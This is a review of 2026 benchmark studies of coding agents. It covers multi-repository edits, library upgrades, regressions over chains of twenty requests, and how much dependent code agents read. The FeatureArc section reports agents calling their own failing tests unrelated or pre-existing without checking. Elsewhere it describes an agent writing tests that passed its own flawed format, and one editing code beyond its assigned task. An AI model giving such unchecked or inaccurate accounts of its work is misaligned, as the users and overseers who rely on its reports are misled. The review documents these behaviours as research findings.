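Google avoids some of this by keeping most of its code in a single repository. According to Spotify's *Fleet Management at Spotify (Part 1)* (2023), a change across many repositories requires finding the code that needs changing, editing it, checking it with a build, and then merging and deploying it, while being ready to stop if a build or deployment fails. The post also cites Hyrum's law, which holds that once an interface has enough users, someone will rely on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises.

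### One request, several repositories

In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.7 million pull requests from 103 software ecosystems, each a group of repositories that support one product or technology. About 6% of the pull requests linked to another repository in the same ecosystem. The researchers used these to build 120 tasks, half bug fixes and half new features, across 41 ecosystems. Each task requires changes in two or three repositories.

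The agent gets one prompt and a folder of repositories as they stood before the change. Most folders also contain up to 20 repositories that don't need to change. The agent solves a task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes in every repository that had to change. To avoid rejecting correct work, the researchers loosened or removed hidden tests in 88 tasks, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

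Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 42.5% of tasks. It completed the required changes in at least one repository in 83% of tasks, so it often did only part of the job.

Two of the researchers sorted the failures into three classes. In the first, the agent doesn't recognise some of the necessary work. In the second, it recognises the work but doesn't deliver it. In the third, it edits every required repository and still fails the tests. For each agent, the table gives the share of failed tasks in each class. The last column is the share of repositories in which all existing tests still passed.

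| Agent | Tasks solved | Work not recognised | Recognised, not delivered | Failed after editing | Existing tests preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.5% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.8 Max | 37.5% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% | 92.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 35.0% | 25.6% | 6.4% | 67.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.5% | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% | 85.1% |
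| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.3 | 20.0% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.8% | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% | 95.9% |

Because agents failed different numbers of tasks, similar percentages of failures can represent different counts. Codex failed to recognise necessary work in 26 of the 120 tasks and Gemini in 40. Gemini's most common problem was a different one. In one task, for example, it planned changes to both a client and a server, made 113 calls to read or search the code, and edited neither.

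The first class also leaves out some cases of overlooked code, because an agent that edits every required repository falls into the third class even if it misses something inside one of them. In a task on the Rust programming language, Claude Opus 5 updated most of the build system but treated one startup script as a separate issue and didn't change it. This counts as a failure after editing, even though the agent missed part of the impact set.

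### The Sentry case and others like it

Sentry, a company whose software tracks errors, publishes a separate library for each programming language. One task required the Go, Python and Ruby libraries to follow the same rule for continuing a trace, which is the record of a request as it moves between programs. Codex wrote, "The target is the Go SDK." It later read the Python library's code as a reference but didn't change it. The Go library passed all 14 of its fail-to-pass tests, while the Python library passed none of its 22 and the Ruby library none of its 13.

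Wang and colleagues then gave Codex the same prompt in three separate runs, each with only one of the repositories. Codex completed all three, so it had already been able to write the Python and Ruby code.

The three libraries don't rely on each other, so Codex broke nothing in the other two by changing only the Go library. Strictly speaking, it didn't miss a dependency. In 24 of the 120 tasks, several repositories likewise need the same behaviour without relying on each other. In the other 96, one repository relies on something that another provides, as checkout relies on pricing.

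An agent can also look at the right repository and misjudge it. In a task on Swagger, a set of tools for describing web services, Codex wrongly concluded that a library already handled lists correctly and fixed only the user interface. The library failed all five tests that a correct fix should have made pass.

In another Sentry task, Codex edited both the service that sends a description of an error and the service that receives it. The task required a structured description with separate fields. Codex used plain text in both services and in its own tests, so those tests passed. The receiving service passed only one of its six hidden fail-to-pass tests.

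Codex solved 36 of 89 tasks when it had all the repositories in one run. It solved 32 when it worked on each repository in a separate run, which took about three times as many requests to the model. In the single runs, 73 repositories failed. Separate runs fixed 12 of the 20 that Codex had left unedited, but only five of the 53 that it had edited. Starting an agent inside a repository gives it a strong hint that something there needs to change, so the 12 fixes suggest that Codex had overlooked or forgotten work that it was able to do.

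Separate runs, though, can leave an agent guessing about code in another repository. In a task on Ansible, a system for automating computer administration, code in one repository had to read records written by code in another. Codex looked up how the records were stored when it had both repositories, but without the second one it guessed the names of the table and the field, and got both wrong.

### How much existing behaviour survived

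In *WideSWE*, agents kept every existing test passing in 84% to 96% of the repositories that needed changes and had such tests. Few tasks failed only because of a regression. Agents far more often left the requested behaviour incomplete, which suggests that breaking working code is not their main problem.

Gemini's 95.9% is the highest figure but the least impressive, because it comes largely from leaving code alone. Codex's 91% means it broke at least one existing test in about 20 of 221 repositories. The rate of such breakage was 13% for new features and 5% for bug fixes.

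These tests also cover only the repositories that the original developers had to change. If an agent's edit broke a consumer in another repository in the folder, the score wouldn't reflect it. In the shop, if a benchmark tested only pricing and checkout, an agent could pass every test of existing behaviour even though its edit made the refund job reject every request.

### Testing every mixture of old and new

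A developer can change two repositories for the same request even when changing one would have been enough. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by testing all 2ᴺ combinations of old and new versions of a task's N repositories. It keeps a task only if the target tests fail on every combination except the one where all the repositories are new.

Suppose the shop's target test requires the pricing function to return 2500 and the customer to pay $25. The new checkout divides the price by 100.

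| Pricing | Checkout | Function returns | Customer pays | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 25 | $25 | Fails |
| New | Old | 2500 | $2,500 | Fails |
| Old | New | 25 | $0.25 | Fails |
| New | New | 2500 | $25 | Passes |

The check proves that both repositories have to change to meet the request, but not that changing one would break the other, because the target test already fails in the first row. To show breakage, the researchers would have needed to run tests of existing behaviour on the half-updated combinations. For example, a test that the customer pays $25 would pass in the first row and fail in the second. When the request is for a new feature, the half-updated system may work as well as before and just lack the feature.

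CrossSWE contains 171 tasks, and all but six involve two repositories. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest with 58.48%, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 52.63% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.29%. All the models used the same simple agent software for running commands. The scores aren't comparable with WideSWE's because the tasks and models differ.

Chen and colleagues read the failed runs and assigned each a primary cause. Inconsistency between repositories, such as two that expect different message formats, was the primary cause of 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's, 40.7% of GLM-5.3 Flash's and 29.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's.

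Despite that result, another experiment in the same paper suggests that coordination is not the main obstacle. It split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks that each required changes in only one repository, with both still available. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only to 64.55%, and DeepSeek's to 61.81%.

If GPT-6.1 Sol could solve a joint task exactly when it could solve each side alone, its joint score would be at most 64.55%, and about 42% (0.6455 × 0.6455) if success on one side were unrelated to success on the other. Its actual score of 58.48% is much closer to the upper figure. The model therefore seems to have failed mostly on tasks where even one side was too hard, and having to change both sides lowered its score relatively little. Some of the one-sided failures may still be inconsistencies, since an agent that changes only checkout has to match the format that pricing uses.

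### Stated and discovered requirements

If a user asks the shop's agent to return prices in cents and keep checkout charging the right amount, the user has stated the cross-repository requirement and the agent has to carry it out. If the user asks only for prices in cents, the agent has to discover that the change affects checkout.

CrossSWE tests the first kind of request. Its prompts describe the behaviour required across the repositories, and the agent receives only the repositories involved. An agent could therefore score 100% without ever noticing on its own that an edit would affect another project.

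WideSWE leaves more to the agent. It combines the original requests from all the repositories into one prompt, which describes the behaviour that the developers wanted. The agent still has to work out which repositories that behaviour involves, often with irrelevant ones in the same folder. The 26 tasks in which Codex left work unrecognised are evidence that it sometimes can't, or doesn't, do this. But the developers had already done much of the thinking about consequences before any agent saw the task. Somebody at Sentry, for example, had decided that the rule should apply to three libraries.

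An experiment could test whether an agent discovers the affected consumers in other repositories by giving it only the seed change and then running those consumers' existing tests. In the closest experiment so far, Su and colleagues had small trained models list the consumers at risk.

### Repairing a project after a library changes

Most programs also rely on libraries that other people maintain in separate repositories. When a new version of a library changes its behaviour, each project that upgrades has to adapt. An agent can make the upgrade by editing a version number on one line, but the effects come from library code that it may never open.

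In *BUMP*, Reyes, Gamage and colleagues (2024) collected 571 one-line changes to a library's version that broke the build of a Java project. In 43% of cases, the project no longer compiled, and in another 33% it compiled but failed its tests. A library brings in other libraries it needs, so changing one version can change several libraries at once. This happened in 316 of the 571 cases, including one in which 81 libraries changed.

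*Breaking-Good* (2024) traced 38 of BUMP's 243 compilation failures (16%) to a library that the project had only through another library. Usually, the new version of that other library had stopped bringing it in, but the project's own code still used it. Every update in BUMP broke something, so these figures don't show how often updates cause damage.

Early repair methods started from the compiler's errors. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested five models. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now old, fixed 78% of the individual errors but only 27% of the builds, since one remaining error is enough to stop a build. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) notes that changes in behaviour may appear only after the code compiles again. These changes are hard to detect even with tests generated to find them. According to *VulnBump* (2026), tests generated to catch the broken updates in BUMP found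 at most 30.3% of them, and almost all the failures they found were crashes.

Two newer benchmarks share the name DepBench. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) built its version from 203 upgrades that automated services had proposed and people had to finish. The agent receives the old project and an instruction to upgrade. It can run the project's tests, so it can react to failures as well as anticipate them, but hidden tests decide the result. GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 scored highest at 49.3%, and Codex with the same model scored 48.8%.

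The most common label for failed runs was incomplete migration (36.5%), where the agent updates some of the affected code and misses the rest. Other language models assigned these labels, and one of the examples is debatable. A library for working with GitLab changed its IDs from the integer type int to int64. Codex and Copilot both adopted int64 in one part of a project but converted the IDs back to int in another. Both failed because the hidden tests required int64 throughout, but the library's migration guide allows developers to convert the IDs back.

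Luo and colleagues also gave the agents general instructions to read the migration guide, search for every affected use and test the final edit. With these instructions, Copilot solved 115 tasks instead of 100, and Codex solved 105 instead of 99.

The other DepBench, from *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing anticipation because agents couldn't build the project or run its tests while they wrote the repair. It uses 95 upgrades of ten popular libraries. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 87.4% of them, far more than the same agent and model passed on the first DepBench, where they could run tests. The upgrades were well documented, so the model may have learned many of the required edits in training. Each task also came with about ten source files, and the median human repair touched ten files, so agents may have been spared much of the search for files to change.

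Yang and colleagues attribute most failures to empty patches, where the model wrongly concludes that the project is still compatible and changes nothing. That would be a clear failure of prediction, but their counts conflict. They report 21 empty patches for Codex, so it could have passed at most 74 tasks, but they also report that it passed 83.

Their results on release notes are more reliable. When they added the library's full notes to the prompt, the pass rate fell from 87.4% to 73.7% for Codex and from 81.1% to 57.9% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They then had a model reduce the notes to short rules pairing each old name with its replacement, and listed the lines in the project that used the old names. Given those rules, that list and some advice on the type of change, GPT-5.5 reached a pass rate of 89.5% in a single response.

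## Breakage that surfaces in later edits

Most benchmarks grade an agent's work once, right after the edit, and then discard the repository. Some damage only appears when someone changes the code again. Suppose the shop's agent makes the pricing function return cents and correctly updates all five consumers, so every test passes. A month later, another user asks for gift cards. A new agent finds nothing in the code indicating that prices are in cents, so it writes code that rejects a $50 gift card for a $25 shirt, because 50 is less than 2500. No test of the first edit could have caught this, because the gift-card code didn't exist yet.

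The second agent might instead notice the odd numbers and switch the function back to dollars, which would undo the first user's request. A benchmark can detect either failure only if it keeps the repository and sends another request.

### Chains of twenty requests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon, introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark built from the commit histories of 140 Python projects. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests each. For the median request, the original developers changed 73 lines in three files.

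Each request starts a new conversation, with the repository as the agent left it. The agent gets a description of the behaviour it should add. It can read the code and past commits, and run any tests it finds. It doesn't see the earlier requests or conversations, and nobody tells it that the request is part of a chain.

After each request, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, except tests for behaviour that the developers later changed. The agent never sees the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. A chain is complete if the repository passes every hidden test after request 20. Each model attempted each chain eight times.

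| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure along the way | Attempts with a regression | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
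| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

### Why 95% of requests becomes half of the chains

Cuadron and Gupta also report that the models complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time. This is consistent with the last column of the table because each of these requests starts on code that passes every earlier test. Inside a chain, a request also counts as failed if a test from an earlier request was already failing and still fails afterwards. If an agent gets request 3 wrong and never fixes it, requests 4 to 20 all count as failures, even if every new feature works.

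Across the ten models' first attempts, 73.0% of requests ended with every test passing. Another 18.3% failed only because of an older failure, and new failures appeared in 8.6%.

A small risk per request adds up over 20 requests, as it did over repeated rounds of edits in SWE-CI. For Claude Opus 5.5, each request has about a 2.8% chance of causing a failure if no earlier request has caused one, so about 57% of chains should have no failures. For Claude Opus 4.8, the chance is about 6%, so the expected share is 29%. The measured shares in the table are close to these, at 55.8% and 27.5%.

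If each of 20 independent requests had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time, so the drop from 95% to an average of 51% isn't evidence that agents get steadily worse as a chain goes on. The models did better than 36% partly because failures clustered in the same difficult chains and partly because the models repaired some failures before the end. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 chains, and none completed another 44.

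### What breaks first

The first failure in a chain is the easiest to interpret because nothing was broken before it. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model assign a cause to each first failure. It attributed 44% to regression and about 11% each to unfinished requirements and faulty logic. It labeled another 24% as suspected benchmark faults.

The test results, which don't depend on a model's judgement, show almost the same share of regressions. In 38.5% of first failures, the agent passed every test for the new request and broke only older behaviour, so a benchmark that tested only the new feature would have missed these failures.

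Agents mostly broke features that they had added themselves. A previously passing test failed in 1,251 of the failures labelled as regressions, counting both the first failure in a chain and later ones. In 1,111 of those, the test came from an earlier request in the same chain. When a chain's first failure broke an earlier request, the most recent request it broke was a median of three requests back, and at least five back in about a third of cases.

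Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point, only 27% passed again later in the chain, usually within one or two requests.

### Whether the agents could have known

The agents had never seen the tests they broke or the requests those tests were written to check. In an ordinary project they would often have both, because developers keep each feature's tests in the repository and the original request may still be in an issue tracker. BOBA-Bench therefore removes much of the evidence an agent would need to anticipate a regression.

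Cuadron and Gupta measured part of the effect by giving models code that passed every earlier test, once with those tests in the repository and once without. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 completed the next request 4 to 5 points more often when the tests were visible. The tests helped partly by protecting against regressions and partly by revealing names and conventions that the next request relied on without stating.

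The old behaviour is still in the code even without the tests. The agent mentioned at the start, which looked for earlier expectations and found none, was working on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 had added three decorators, labels that a programmer writes above a function, and each could be used alone to register a command. Request 9 was to make all three work together on one function, and it didn't mention using one alone.

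Before editing, GPT-5.6 Sol read its own earlier code and named standalone use as something it might need to preserve. It then saw that the code was only one commit old and wrongly decided that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its edit made the combined form work but broke two tests of the standalone form. Five other models completed the request on their first attempt. Across all models, 12 of 24 graded attempts succeeded.

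Another case was less fair to the agent. In lkml, a Python library for a data-modelling language, request 2 removed a colon from some of the program's output, but the tests in the repository still required it because the updated versions were hidden. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 had to add an unrelated method. It noticed the two failing tests, confirmed that they had failed before its own edit, and restored the colon to make them pass, which broke two hidden tests. The agent had responded sensibly to misleading evidence, although fixing those tests wasn't part of its task. An agent that left the function alone would have passed without anticipating anything, and 43 of 47 attempts did pass.

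Most of the failures were avoidable. For 4,614 of the 4,787 requests with a new failure, another model or another attempt completed the same request starting from correct code. But when a second model reran the suspicious cases, it attributed 795 of the failures, or about 17%, to the hidden tests. The regression rates in the table therefore include some broken contracts that an agent could have read from the code and others that it could only have guessed. Nobody has counted how many fall into each group.

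### Bad foundations or unfinished work

When a later request fails, the agent's earlier code may be to blame in two ways. It may work but be hard to build on, or it may contain a mistake that nobody noticed. Cuadron and Gupta tested these two causes separately.

For the first, they had models attempt the same request on the developers' code and on code the models had written themselves. They let each model retry the earlier requests until its code passed every hidden test. Across eleven models, the success rate on a model's own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, with an average drop of one point. The comparison leaves out stretches of history that a model couldn't complete even with retries, so it applies only to agent code that works.

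For the second, they let five models continue after a mistake that nobody reported. The models then failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after correct work. Part of that gap arises because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. When three of the models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than after an unreported mistake. The smallest difference, for Claude Fable 5, could be due to chance.

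Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a similar conclusion with weaker models and shorter sequences. They built 100 sequences of three tasks each from 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stayed the same, so only the inherited code differed. They ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

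In the table, "fully solved" means the agent finished the new task and all tests from earlier tasks passed too. The last column compares success on the new task alone.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Fully solved from developers' code | Fully solved from own code | New task alone, own code minus developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
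| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be chance. When an agent's earlier work passed its tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Both versions start the first task from identical code, but the agents did 1.8 points better on it in the runs that went on to use their own code, which gives a sense of how much results vary between runs.

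The 14-point gap in the top row includes more than breakage, because the agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks and many of the failures they inherited were features they had never finished. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. The 5.6-point gap is a better estimate of the harm to later work, since it doesn't depend on whether the old failures remain.

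Pan and colleagues describe how such a mistake can spread in python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes. An agent split text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings. When it was later given a related task, it read its own code, copied the method and failed for the same reason. The agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead.

### When the code that breaks doesn't exist yet

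In another of their cases, the first edit passed the tests for its own task and the next one, and caused trouble only in the third. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs, work with Python 3, which replaced the function xrange with range. The original developer added a line that made xrange another name for range throughout the file, but the agent replaced xrange only inside the method that the task exercised.

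Later commits in the project's history added code that used xrange elsewhere in the file. The third task was to allow Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. When the agent worked from its own earlier code, eight of ten tests failed because names that the new code relied on were no longer defined. The same agent solved the task when it worked from the developer's code.

The agent couldn't have found this problem with a dependency graph, because the code that broke was written after the first edit. At most, the agent could have anticipated that people used to the old name might keep using it. The practical harm may also be smaller than this case suggests. The people who wrote the later code knew that xrange worked in their version of the file. If they had been working in the agent's version, they would have seen the error the first time they ran their code.

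### Larger tasks and continuous conversations

*SWE-Milestone* uses 98 larger tasks from seven projects in five programming languages. The developers changed about 27 files per task on average. Models from early 2026 scored more than 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but the best score was 38% when they had to build on their own work. At most 13.4% of tasks ended with every required test passing, and most of those were early tasks that depended on little else.

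The score combines recall, the share of a task's fail-to-pass tests that the agent makes pass, with an unusual kind of precision:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

As the sequences went on, the agents' total recall grew at an almost steady rate, while their total precision levelled off. They could still add features late in a sequence, but they broke more in the process.

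The precision measure penalizes broken tests heavily, though. An average task has 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that should keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 and breaks 17 others has a precision of 0.51, even though 99.7% of the existing tests still pass. One mistake in widely shared code can dominate this measure, as it can the per-test regression rate. BOBA-Bench avoids this by counting requests instead of tests.

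Regressions look much rarer in a study from Tencent. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features, each built in two to ten stages. The agent worked through all the stages of a feature in one conversation, so it had already read every earlier request. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Among runs where the new behaviour worked at every stage, only 7.3% ended with part of the feature broken.

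That is far below the 23% to 43% of attempts with a regression in BOBA-Bench, but BOBA-Bench's chains have 20 requests, while the features average fewer than four stages. About 2.5% of BOBA-Bench requests caused a regression, and at that rate about 7% of attempts would have one within three requests. The two results may therefore be closer than they look. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in tasks and languages, and the Tencent figure leaves out runs where a stage had already failed.

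Wang and colleagues found that unnoticed mistakes did more harm than regressions. Agents made the next stage's new behaviour work 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, but 22.6% of the time after one that failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

### Noticing the mistake

Agents usually test their work before they submit it, but passing the tests they choose is weak evidence that an edit works. In BOBA-Bench, they ran tests before 97% of submissions. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions still failed the hidden tests for the new request, barely below the 8.6% for all submissions. Agents may also dismiss a failing test. In the Tencent study, 367 stages ended with the agent's own last test failing. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had been there before, but it had run the same test on the old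 code to check in only 23 of the 321.

A second agent could review the work instead. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct one from the same model for the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one, and could write and run tests.

The ten models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted fewer wrong implementations but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling them apart, but it still rejected only about 23% of the wrong implementations, along with 8% of the correct ones. Some of the wrong implementations had broken an earlier request, which is hard to spot without knowing what that request asked for. The experiment is therefore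 a better test of reviewing without context than of reviewing with the project's full history.

Reliable outside feedback helped more. In another experiment, after each failed request, the agent received a notice that verification had failed and an instruction to fix the repository, but no description of what was wrong. It had one chance to repair its work before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 points. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help.

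The repairs come too late to count as anticipation, and they raised the share of attempts with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Naming the failing tests worked better than just reporting a failure. In a version of the experiment that kept each chain in one conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46% of its mistakes when the message named the tests, compared with 30% when it didn't. Kimi K3 improved by about the same amount. It took about three rounds of the vague message to match the result of naming the tests once.

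The person reporting the problem doesn't have to be right every time. The researchers also sent the message after some correct submissions, and in about 98% of those cases the code still passed after the agent's unnecessary repair. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit.

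## Whether agents look for dependents before editing, and whether telling them helps

An agent that breaks the shop's refund job may never have opened that job's code, and a list of dependents (the code that relies on what is being edited) would help the agent find it. Such a list would not have helped the agent that broke two of its own tests in cleo, because that agent had read the relevant code and misjudged it.

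Researchers have measured how much relevant code agents read, whether agents use tools that would show them dependents or the consequences of an edit, and what changes when agents are given that information. No published study appears to record what share of a function's dependents a current agent opens before its first edit.

### Four ways to find a dependent

Most coding agents start with text search. Suppose the shop's pricing function is called get_price. A search for that name finds the lines in checkout and invoicing that call it. It misses the tax report, which mentions only invoicing's function, so the agent has to search for that function too. The refund job mentions neither function, so to find it the agent would have to notice that checkout writes to the orders table and then search for the table's name.

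When a name is common, a search can instead return too many matches. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a run on the web framework Django in which Codex searched for "resolve", got 83 matches and ended up in the wrong file.

Opening a file shows what its code calls, but not what calls it. An agent could read every line of the pricing file without learning that checkout calls it. Some agents also delegate reading to helper agents. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code's helpers return summaries instead of the code they read, and that a helper had already opened half of the code that Claude Code read twice. If a summary leaves out a caller, the main agent may never learn about it.

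Many code editors rely on a language server, a program that indexes a codebase and can list every reference to a function. Unlike text search, it ignores comments and unrelated functions that share the name. But it misses the same dependencies as a call graph, so it would not find the refund job. The agent also has to think to query it. In a pilot on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues offered an agent an optional call-graph tool, but the agent mostly kept using text search.

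Running the tests can expose a broken dependent of any kind, even one linked only through a database table, but only after the edit and only if the agent runs the right tests. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and run the existing tests related to a task. The agents ran all of them correctly in 52.0% of cases, missed some in 17.5% and missed all in 17.0%. In the remaining 13.5%, they couldn't work out how to run the project.

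Few methods find faulty code better than text search. For 83.2% of 274 bug reports, the top five suggestions from Codex, which uses text search, included every function that had to change. LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code, did this for 59.5% with the same model. But a bug report usually contains words that also appear in the faulty code, whereas a request to return cents contains nothing that would lead a search to the refund code.

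Agents don't seem to follow dependencies from file to file either. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) compared the order in which agents visited code with random reorderings of the same visits. Agents moved from one piece of code to a linked one no more often than expected by chance. The files an agent touched did form a connected area of the graph, so agents worked in related code without following the links through it. The comparison covers only the 46.2% of visited items that the researchers could match to the graph.

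### How much of the necessary code agents read

For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed to complete each of 1,136 tasks from 66 projects. They started from the human fix and traced the functions, classes and data connected to it. To check that they had marked enough, they gave GPT-5 only that code and tested whether it could write a working fix.

The researchers then ran four models on 500 of the tasks with the same simple agent software. The table compares the marked code with the code each agent had settled on before writing its patch. "Dropped" is the benchmark's measure of useful code that an agent found but no longer used at the end.

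| Model | Recall, files | Precision, files | Recall, functions and classes | Precision, functions and classes | Dropped | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 63.1% | 44.9% | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 36.9% | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 57.6% | 0.44 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 0.43 | 36.4% |

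Even the best of these models, all from 2025, missed more than a quarter of the necessary files. The two that covered more functions and classes also solved more tasks. More elaborate agent software didn't improve the models' choice of what to read. With GPT-5, a graph-based agent called Prometheus had a file precision of only 33.6%, though it solved slightly more tasks (51.2%) than the simple agent.

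The dropped code suggests that agents don't always use what they find. But dropping code can also be correct. An agent that opens the email receipt code, sees that it uses only the order number, and moves on is doing what a careful engineer would do.

The benchmark marks the code a developer needs to write the fix, not the code the fix could break, so an agent that opened the refund job to check that the fix wouldn't break it would probably score lower on precision. The benchmark therefore shows that agents miss some of the code they need to read, but not how often they look for dependents.

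*SWE-sweep* (2026), which has agents look for bugs on their own, also found that agents read or edited many more of the relevant files than they fully repaired. In 42 runs, an agent changed its patch and lost a fix it had already made.

### Proposing an edit instead of an explanation

An agent that starts editing before it understands the code is unlikely to predict what the edit will break. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding separately by asking agents to explain a project without changing it. The researchers took 500 questions from GitHub discussions about 50 projects and ran 20 models inside Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted answer into a checklist of facts, then graded the agents' answers against it.

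GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. Opus 4.6 gave perfect answers most often, but only 27.5% of the time. Answers usually scored higher for clarity than for facts. GPT-5.2, for example, earned 84.7% of the points for clarity and 60.3% for facts.

Yang and colleagues use the term "edit bias" for when a model proposes new code in response to a question that asks it to explain existing code. They sorted poor answers, those scoring below 60%, by their main fault. Edit bias was the main fault in 10.4% of GPT-5.2's poor answers, 13.0% of Claude's and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Averaged over the three models, 18.9% of poor answers failed mainly because the model didn't find the relevant files, and 32.7% because it found the code but misread it. Gemini 3 Flash assigned these labels, and the researchers checked only the edit bias labels by hand.

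The paper's main example is debatable. A user of adk-python, a library for building agents, asked for a setting to control where the program saves its logs, because the program crashed on Windows, where creating a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) requires special permission. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, which wouldn't have stopped the crash. The project's maintainer proposed copying the file instead of linking to it. Both answers change the code, and the user had asked for the change GPT-5.2 described. GPT-5.2's mistake was to take the request literally without investigating the crash. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it switches a function to cents without checking the code that depends on it.

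### Offering agents a forecast

The trained predictors described earlier help only if an agent consults them and acts on their predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models that can process images would do both. The simulated tasks were two grid puzzles, navigating through rooms, and moving objects with a robot arm. Before each action, a model could try it in a copy of the environment and see exactly what would happen.

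| Model | Used the simulator at least once | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
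| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, even though its forecasts were accurate. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its performance fell the most. When the researchers required a simulation before each action, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

In a second set of tasks, the models answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to show what would happen next. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it in 0.2% of cases. Avoiding it may have been sensible, because the generated frames were sometimes flawed and using them made almost no difference to accuracy.

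Qian and colleagues estimate that models misused about 15% of the forecasts. Some models replanned repeatedly without acting. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, so they could use the forecast to confirm that choice but not to find a better one. Models that ran more simulations tended to fail more, although this may be because they ran more when they were already stuck.

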